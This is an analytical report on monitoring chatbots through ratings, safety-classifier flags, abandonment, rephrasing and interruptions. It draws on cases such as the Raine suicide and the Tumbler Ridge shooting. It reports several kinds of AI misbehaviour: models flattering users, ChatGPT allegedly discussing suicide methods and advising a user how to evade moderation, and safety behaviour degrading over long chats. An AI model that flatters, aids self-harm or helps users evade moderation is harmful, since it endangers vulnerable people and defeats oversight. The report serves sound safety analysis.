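In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on 2,405 people to test whether sycophancy itself raises ratings, which an observational study can't show. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own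 lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The researchers assigned each participant's version at random.

The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average response, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
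| Likely to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated answers higher when those answers made them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

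These results help explain why users fail to report flattery. A flattering answer changes the judgement they need to rate it accurately. Once a chatbot has persuaded someone that they were right, they will see its support as sound advice. Participants often described the sycophantic versions as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments have limits. They compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being criticised. They measured people's intentions shortly after one exchange. Few chatbot conversations are about who was at fault in a quarrel. In the third experiment nobody established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason to feel surer of themselves.

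The flattery extended beyond this one update. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

A company that reduces sycophancy may therefore lose approval. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was colder, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Approval fails the test of response to change because it rose in the April trial when the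 model became more sycophantic, and seems to have fallen among some users when a later model became less so.

### Which failures users can see

Ratings are a better signal when users can check the answer themselves. A person who asked for a table and got a paragraph can see the mistake at once, and so can a programmer whose new code crashes. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but did not say how many faults it had found this way.

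Meta's data offer some evidence that thumbs-downs reflect real disappointment. People who gave a larger share of thumbs-downs on their first day were less likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. The data don't show what went wrong or whether users were right to be disappointed.

Claude's ratings offer less direct evidence. Software's share of the rated conversations fell during the year Sharma and colleagues studied, and they suggest that programmers may have had less to complain about as the models improved. If so, the earlier ratings reflected real coding failures. But the share could also have fallen because different people were using Claude or because users changed what they chose to rate.

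Refusals are easy to see but hard to interpret, because a thumbs-down may mean that the chatbot wrongly turned down a harmless request or that it rightly turned down a dangerous one. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of Love reactions sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because users tend not to reward them. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety score to counter the bias.

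A plausible falsehood is much harder for users to catch, because they usually don't know the answer when they ask. Meta's users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, and the predictor trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Users can likewise miss a fault in code that runs smoothly but calculates the wrong result.

The April update flattered users so heavily that they stopped believing it and noticed the problem. Their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching on the weekend it decided to withdraw the model, though the company didn't say how much of it came from thumbs-down ratings and how much from written complaints. Users' ratings had probably also helped to cause the fault. If the flattery had been subtler, users might have believed it, and the model might have stayed in place for months.

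Keeping some ratings out of training wouldn't solve this problem, because the users who gave them would have the same blind spots as other users. A company also needs reviewers who aren't the ones being flattered. They could check facts and read a random sample of conversations, including ones that users liked. OpenAI had such reviewers on its Model Behavior team in April 2025, and they raised doubts about the update before its release, when no other check had found a problem.

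## Safety-classifier flags: ChatGPT conversations about suicide and violence

Few users rate their conversations, and someone in a crisis has little reason to. A safety classifier can detect danger that nobody reports. This model estimates how likely each message is to belong to a category such as self-harm or violence, and the operator's software flags messages that score above a set threshold.

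Flags came before deaths in two cases that led to lawsuits against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar without telling the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

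### From a score to a response

The operator chooses the score above which a message counts as flagged, and this choice can greatly change the number of flags. Of the 377 flagged messages in Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. A threshold of 50% would therefore have discarded just over half of the flags, and a threshold of 90% would have discarded 94%.

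A flag has no effect until a person or other software acts on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review conversations flagged for possible violence, along with the user's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer investigation or ban the user. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

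OpenAI handles self-harm differently. In August 2025 it said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Since that autumn, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if the software and human reviewers detect acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar option for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative. If reviewers see a serious concern, that person gets a short notice with none of the conversation in it. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

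ChatGPT's replies can change too, for example by suggesting a helpline. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing potentially dangerous information when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

### Hazards, failures and possible near misses

Classifiers can flag the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. A flag on a user's message means that a hazard may be present, like a child at the edge of a road, while a flag on a reply means that the chatbot may have failed, like a car that doesn't slow down for the child. When a flagged message gets a good reply, the chatbot may have averted harm. That is the closest thing to a near miss in this setting, but it is hard to confirm, because the user may never have been in danger or may still be in danger.

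An operator who adds these events together, or tracks only one of them, can easily misread a trend. The figures below are invented.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged user messages | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Good replies to them | 9,500 | 19,400 |
| Bad replies to them | 500 | 600 |
| Share of replies that were bad | 5% | 3% |

The chatbot gave bad replies to a smaller share of dangerous messages in the second month, but it received twice as many such messages, so the total number of bad replies rose. The failure rate is the right figure for judging the new software, while the number of bad replies better reflects the amount of harm. Neither figure includes bad replies to dangerous messages that the classifier missed.

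OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that updates cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. OpenAI also used these guidelines to train the model, so part of the improvement may only reflect training to meet them. Mental health clinicians also judged replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. This supports a real improvement, although GPT-4o is older than the model used as the baseline for the 65% estimate.

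The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies across the topics they judged. Two people labelling replies good or bad by coin toss would agree on half. A competent clinician would therefore defend some of the replies that a classifier marks as failures.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

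| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 150,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 70,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 150,000 |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

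OpenAI described these as initial estimates that could change substantially. Because the conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. OpenAI also wrote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. The post gives no precision or recall for the classifiers behind the estimates, so nobody outside the company can correct the 0.15% figure for false alarms or missed cases.

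OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates in 2026. It does publish exact counts of some other safety reports. For example, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June.

Suicide is too rare for these signs to predict deaths by themselves. At an assumed rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 190 of every 100 million users would die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs, they would be only about one in 800 of the 150,000 users who do. A sign of suicidal intent still deserves a careful reply because the distress is itself a harm.

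### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. The complaint alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note.

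His use of ChatGPT grew at the same time, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint. Flags rose about eightfold and chats by very roughly the same factor, so the flagged share of his messages may have stayed near 1%. An analyst who measured flags per message, as one measures crashes per mile, could have seen no escalation.

The weekly count is the better warning here. Miles are a sensible measure of exposure for cars because each extra mile adds another chance to crash. But if a teenager writes about suicide ten times as often, also writing ten times as much about other things doesn't make him safer. The natural unit for this kind of harm is one person observed for a week, so the software has to add up flags across that person's conversations.

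Software that scores each item separately can miss a risk that earlier messages reveal. According to the complaint, the last picture Raine uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk a few hours before his mother found his body, although he had already discussed suicide with ChatGPT many times. In its 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that some risks become clear only from a pattern within or across conversations, and said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise them.

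The numbers in the complaint are allegations. The complaint says that OpenAI's systems recorded the flags in real time, but it attributes the score for the last picture to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. The parents had found the conversations on their son's devices, so their lawyers may have run some or all of the messages through the classifier after his death. In that case the numbers would be evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but not of what anyone at the company could see at the time. The count of 377 also doesn't separate Raine's messages from ChatGPT's replies, so it mixes signs of danger with possible failures by the chatbot.

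OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' accounts of the replies could be true. A high share of good replies is weak evidence that a particular user was safe, because good replies don't cancel out a few that help someone to die. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges, which makes a mix of good and harmful replies more likely for someone who used ChatGPT as heavily as Raine did.

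### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT and set off automated alerts. Israel National News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's staff debated whether the messages pointed to a real threat. Some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

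At the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reported. The company said it had found no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

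The classifier and the reviewers had found a dangerous person, but the case did not meet the requirement of imminent danger. OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent in June, since the attack came eight months later. But a surrogate safety signal is useful mainly because it can come early, and a rule that requires imminent danger excludes the earliest warnings.

Two weeks after the attack, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's new criteria in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

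The letter suggests that the company had begun revising its criteria several months earlier. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because an operator that widens its referral criteria can apply them to old cases. If the new criteria were in place before February, a search through accounts already banned for violence could have found Van Rootselaar's in time to tell the police.

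O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. O'Leary didn't mention in the letter whether the software had flagged any messages from that account.

### What the courts are considering

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 2 September, alleging that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Claims over the shooting reached 37 that month (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

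British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety team members who had recommended contacting the police. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

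OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's special legal duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Altman has separately apologised for not alerting the police. The motion became public with most of its redactions removed on 7 December. In it, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

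OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. A system that counted refusals per user might also have treated that total as a serious warning. How serious depends on the period it covers, how many refusals came after the ban, and how many a typical user receives.

OpenAI faces several other suits over ChatGPT users who later harmed themselves or others. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three new suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

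### Do flags have the same causes as the harm?

The case for a common cause is stronger for messages about suicide than for hard braking. Suicidal thoughts lead some people both to write about suicide and to attempt it, and a message can state the intention outright. Messages about violence are harder to interpret, because novelists, history students and frightened people write about it too. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports on a complaint alleging that ChatGPT wrote such stories for Van Rootselaar, so some of her conversations may have looked like fiction.

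Counting flags over time only partly solves this. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 2,100 harmless messages a week, about as many as Raine allegedly sent by April, would get about two false flags a week. If false flags were independent of each other, that person would almost never get 20 in a week. But a novelist who spends a week on a murder scene could easily get 20, all for the same reason.

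### Do flags rise and fall with harm?

Flags came before the deaths in both cases, and in Raine's they allegedly became more frequent as his death approached. This shows that flags can give a warning, but not how often they do, since both cases came to light because people died. Nobody has published records of users whose flags rose in the same way but who recovered, and there may be far more of these users. Google's example of a dangerous freeway merge has the same weakness, because it seems it was chosen for its crash record.

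Researchers still need to compare users' flags in the weeks before a suicide with the flags of similar users who lived, just as Guo and colleagues compared drowsiness before crashes with drowsiness in ordinary driving. With the consent of the families, such a study could show how much higher the odds of suicide are among users with a given pattern of flags. Researchers could also follow up a sample of flagged users who agreed to take part, which would capture suicide attempts as well as deaths.

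OpenAI's published accounts of its flags don't include such a comparison, and outsiders can't easily make one without the company's records. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December a judge rejected the company's request to keep secret the conversations quoted in the lawsuits, but the parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs. More conversations from people who went on to kill would help reviewers recognise the warning signs, but they can't show how many harmless users write similar things.

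### Do flags stay reliable once someone acts on them?

OpenAI's own defence gives good reason to doubt that fewer flags mean less danger. The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent material. OpenAI replies that after a series of cautious answers she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If that account is right, the stricter replies probably also left OpenAI with fewer messages to flag, yet she went on to kill eight people.

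A ban can have the same effect. It denies a dangerous person the chatbot's help, which is worth doing, but it also ends the record reviewers were using to judge the danger. The person may go to a competitor that has no access to the earlier flags, or open a second account, as Van Rootselaar did.

Users can also learn to avoid the classifier. Bot Mutiny cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on getting around OpenAI's moderation. So if flags fall after a safety update, the operator can't assume that users are safer. It would have to check whether the flagged users still use the service, and have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations for danger that the classifier no longer catches.

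In her letter, O'Leary promised to periodically reassess the thresholds OpenAI's software uses for violence. As with hard braking, each change will alter the count even if behaviour stays the same. To keep a consistent trend, the company could run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same conversations for a few weeks.

### Early warnings, false alarms and privacy

The more harm a mistaken response would do, the stronger the flag should be. Offering a helpline to someone writing a novel wastes a few seconds. An unnecessary human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger. A mistaken police visit can frighten or endanger the person, especially in a mental health crisis. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for changing ChatGPT's reply and a higher one for human review, and to contact the police only after people have studied the case.

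OpenAI's system roughly follows this pattern, and the main dispute is over the last step. The company made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The figure could mean that the new criteria catch more dangerous people, or that they send the police to more harmless ones. Readers could tell which only if OpenAI published how many cases its reviewers considered and what the police found. The company plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

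At that pace OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. Many people would accept several hundred careful but needless police inquiries if even one referral prevented an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. The case for a broad referral rule is much weaker if the police seldom act on the reports, or if the people reported would rarely have hurt anyone. British Columbia alleges that a warning could have prevented the shooting. Even with a warning in June, though, the police would have had to decide what to do about someone who had described violence but not yet committed any.

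Soon after the attack, Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued for more openness about how companies make these decisions rather than more reporting to the police. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) treats the issue as a balance between safety and privacy. Openness would help outsiders judge a threshold, but it can't fully replace a referral rule because it wouldn't have put anyone in touch with Van Rootselaar.

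Wider reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. When OpenAI confirmed in August 2025 that it might report threats against others, many users reacted angrily to the scanning of their conversations, according to Al-Sibai. Their anger is weak evidence that people stopped confiding in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has published no data on whether they did. A fall in flagged conversations after such an announcement wouldn't show whether users were less distressed or just less willing to disclose their distress.

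Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but also did not report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. An alert to her family might have saved her, but she might not have told ChatGPT if she had expected one.

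The Trusted Contact option avoids much of this conflict because users choose in advance who will hear about a crisis, and ChatGPT tells them before it sends any notice. But the people who most need it may be the least likely to sign up, because they have nobody to nominate or want to keep their thoughts secret. With users' consent, OpenAI could also gather some of the missing evidence about how many of its alerts were right by asking contacts what they found when they checked in.

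## Abandoned sessions, rephrased requests and interruptions

Most conversations produce no rating or classifier flag, but users still leave, ask again, stop the software halfway or carry on talking. Operators can log these actions as implicit feedback for every conversation, without asking users for their opinions. This feedback is hard to interpret because people do the same thing for different reasons.

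### Leaving

Search engine companies met this problem first. They usually treated a search without a click as a failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) used the term "good abandonment" for searches that satisfy the user without a click, such as a search for "1 USD in GBP" where the user can read the exchange rate on the results page.

Three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from the United States, Japan and China in 2008. In each case the user had neither clicked on a result nor searched again within 24 hours. They then judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need by itself. The answer was yes or maybe for 55% of phone searches in the United States, 50% in China and 32% in Japan. For computer searches, the figures were 32%, 23% and 19%.

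Those are upper limits, because Google's real results pages were not ideal. Li and colleagues judged that the real pages had clearly or possibly met the user's need in about 70% of the answerable phone searches and 56% of the answerable computer searches. They couldn't ask the users, so the figures depend on their guesses about what people wanted. Still, an analyst comparing abandonment on phones and computers would have been comparing different mixtures of satisfied and dissatisfied people.

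In a hypothetical chatbot deployment, a company counts a session as abandoned if the user leaves after one answer. 1,000 of 10,000 sessions fail.

| | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded | 1,400 | 7,600 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Users abandon 60% of the sessions that fail, but only 30% of abandoned sessions are failures. Abandonment is still good enough for choosing which sessions to review, because only 5% of the sessions that users don't abandon are failures.

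Abandonment is much less useful for measuring whether the chatbot has improved. Suppose an update makes its answers clearer and failures fall to 800. Users still abandon 60% of the failed sessions, or 480, but they now also leave 2,500 successful sessions after one answer because they need no more. Total abandonment rises by 49%, from 2,000 to 2,980, while failures fall by 20%.

A chatbot company also has less evidence to work with than a search company. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) points out that chatbots get almost no clicks on results. The study recorded users' eye and mouse movements instead, but these varied greatly from person to person and depended heavily on the length of the answer.

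Some monitoring tools nevertheless treat abandonment as strong evidence of failure. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for monitoring AI agents that puts abrupt departures in the same high-confidence category as thumbs-down ratings and software errors, and escalates any session with a signal in that category. At the rates in the invented example, seven in ten of the sessions it escalated for abandonment would have been successes. Counting only abrupt departures may help, but satisfied users can also leave abruptly.

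It is more promising to look at what happened just before the user left. Amazon's researchers did this for the voice assistant Alexa, and counted a departure as a failure only if Alexa had just failed to handle the request.

### Asking again

Rephrasing a request is usually better evidence of failure than abandoning a session, because a satisfied user has little reason to ask for the same thing twice. The second attempt may also contain the correction. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alexa learned from such corrections without manual labelling.

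The researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. They replaced each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as playing the album "Despicable Me", so that different wordings of a request counted together. They marked a session as a failure if it ended with the customer telling Alexa to stop or leaving after an error, and as a success otherwise.

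They then counted how often customers moved from each request to each other request, and how often each request led directly to success or failure. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the present one. For a request s and a possible replacement t, the score is

score(t) = P(success | t) × [P₀(t | s) + P₁(t | s) + P₂(t | s) + …],

where Pₙ(t | s) is the chance that a customer who starts at s is at t after n steps. If some other request scores higher than s does, Alexa substitutes it.

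Suppose Alexa mishears "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist. Of 100 customers in this position, 60 give up and 40 repeat the request more clearly, and 36 of those 40 hear the band they wanted. The misheard request never succeeds by itself, so it scores 0, while the corrected one scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The next time Alexa hears "maj and dragons", it plays Imagine Dragons without asking, so the corrections some customers made also help those who would have given up.

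Human annotators checked 5,679 of these substitutions and judged 93.4% accurate. In a live test lasting more than two weeks, the substitutions cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, Ponnusamy and colleagues counted 11.8 substitutions that significantly improved matters for each one that made them worse. Amazon seems to have measured these failures with software that assessed the customer's words and Alexa's reply, so the live results could miss some of the same errors as the method. The annotators' ratio of 12 to one makes that less worrying.

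One mistake Alexa learned was to replace a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" with "Carter Four". The researchers suggest that the first request had often failed for a time, so customers had asked for something similar instead. The method treated their second choice as a correction of the first, and counted their silence afterwards as success. To limit such mistakes, Amazon compares the results of each substitution with the results when Alexa leaves the request unchanged, and blocks substitutions that do worse.

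### Complaints in chatbot conversations

Alexa could learn this way because many customers make the same short requests. Chatbot users write longer and more varied messages, so researchers have to look for feedback in what people say. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them.

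| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Said the answer was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | 13 |
| Thanked or praised the chatbot | 9 |

The researchers then had a language model search the whole collection of a million conversations. Only about a third were long enough to contain any feedback, because a user who leaves after one answer never comments on it. In the conversations they had read themselves, the model marked 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Many of its errors were debatable, and newer models would probably do better.

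The model found about 15 complaints or corrections for every word of praise, whereas four in five rated conversations with Claude had a thumbs-up. The products and users differ, but how people give feedback probably explains much of the gap. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it achieves little, so an operator can't treat either figure as the share of satisfied users.

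Users who don't complain aren't necessarily satisfied. In a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases in which users responded to one. If that rate held for a modern service, counting complaints would miss more than three-quarters of the errors.

Researchers disagree about how much a company can learn from the complaints it finds. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once when given the complaint and once when given only the original request. They trained two small models on each set of answers, using conversations from two collections, which gave four comparisons. Training on the answers written with the complaint gave the higher score in three of the four comparisons on a test of 80 fairly short questions, but the lower score in all four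 on a test with longer and harder questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often reveal wishes the user hadn't originally stated. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also found that praise can reward bad behaviour. In one of the collections, many of the requests that users followed with praise were attempts to get round the chatbot's safety rules, and the users were praising it to encourage it to continue.

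Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the complaints are useful and that the usual way of scoring answers hides their usefulness. They planted 2,000 faults in good answers and asked models to improve the answers. A large model fixed 86% of the faults without feedback and 96% with it, while a small model fixed 43% without it and 78% with it. In real conversations with real complaints, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

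The figures for real conversations are less reliable, because the software that judged whether a fault was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators there (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted faults. The test also favours the model that saw the complaint, since an answer passes by addressing it. But the criticism of automatic scoring is still serious. For the large model, when only the answer written with feedback had fixed a planted fault, a strong language model asked to choose between the two answers picked the fixed one just 55% of the time. Liu and colleagues also used language models as judges, so they may have undervalued the complaints.

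Both groups could be right, because they tested different uses of complaints. A complaint can help a chatbot fix the answer it refers to, even if it doesn't apply to other conversations. In the 2026 study, a model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the chatbot should change the recipe for that user but not start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

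### Interrupting

Users can also object to what an agent is doing by stopping it while it works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of its turns (continuous stretches of work), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

This near-doubling doesn't mean the agent worked worse for experienced users. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, so beginners could refuse a bad action before it happened and seldom needed to interrupt. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 or more. Without approvals, users have to interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. Anthropic notes that experienced users may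 also give it harder tasks.

A change in who uses the product can therefore look like a change in the product. Suppose beginners interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%. If experienced users' share of turns grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 5.8% to 7.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed. This is the scenario-mix error again. To judge a new version, an operator would have to compare users with similar experience doing similar work.

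Interventions may be more informative in a group of users that changes less. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But staff could also have been learning to write better instructions as the agent improved.

Users also interrupt for different reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. At least 19% were not obviously failures, because the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. An operator can tell which interruptions prevented damage only by reviewing the sessions.

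A safety driver who takes over from an automated car produces the same kind of evidence. The number of these disengagements depends on how often the car makes mistakes, how many of them the driver notices, and how readily the driver takes over when nothing is wrong. A nervous driver will record more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. The distracted safety driver in Tempe took over too late for the disengagement to serve as a warning about the software.

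Improving the system can make this worse if people pay less attention when it seldom fails. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 miles of driving, excluding needless takeovers.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes | 10 | 5 |
| Share that the driver catches | 90% | 40% |
| Disengagements | 9 | 2 |
| Mistakes that nobody catches | 1 | 3 |

The new software makes half as many mistakes, and disengagements fall by 78%, but three times as many mistakes go uncorrected. An operator who looked only at disengagements would think testing had become much safer.

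Attention can fade within a single session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

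Operators can partly separate the system's failures from the person's habits by working out what would have happened without the intervention. A car company can simulate the next few seconds, and a software company can let an agent finish the task in an isolated copy of the project. That would identify needless interventions. To find mistakes that nobody caught, operators need to separately review sessions without interventions.

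An agent can also stop on its own, much as an automated car can hand control back to its driver. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. These stops can happen even when the user isn't vigilant, but only if the software detects that it is in difficulty, and Uber's software in Tempe detected the danger too late.

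### Staying

People who leave, rephrase or interrupt usually want something different from what they got. But someone who has become deeply attached to a chatbot, or whose delusion the chatbot affirms, may want more of the same, so the warning sign may be that they keep talking to it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Conversations tended to continue substantially longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people may express affection when they are already absorbed. The study had no comparison group of heavy users who came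 to no harm, so it can't show how well conversation length distinguishes users who are harmed from those who aren't.

A long conversation can itself add to the danger. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as an exchange grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. *DelusionEval* (2026) provides outside evidence. It had current chatbots continue conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. Giving the chatbots more of the earlier conversation increased the rates of several behaviours linked to delusions.

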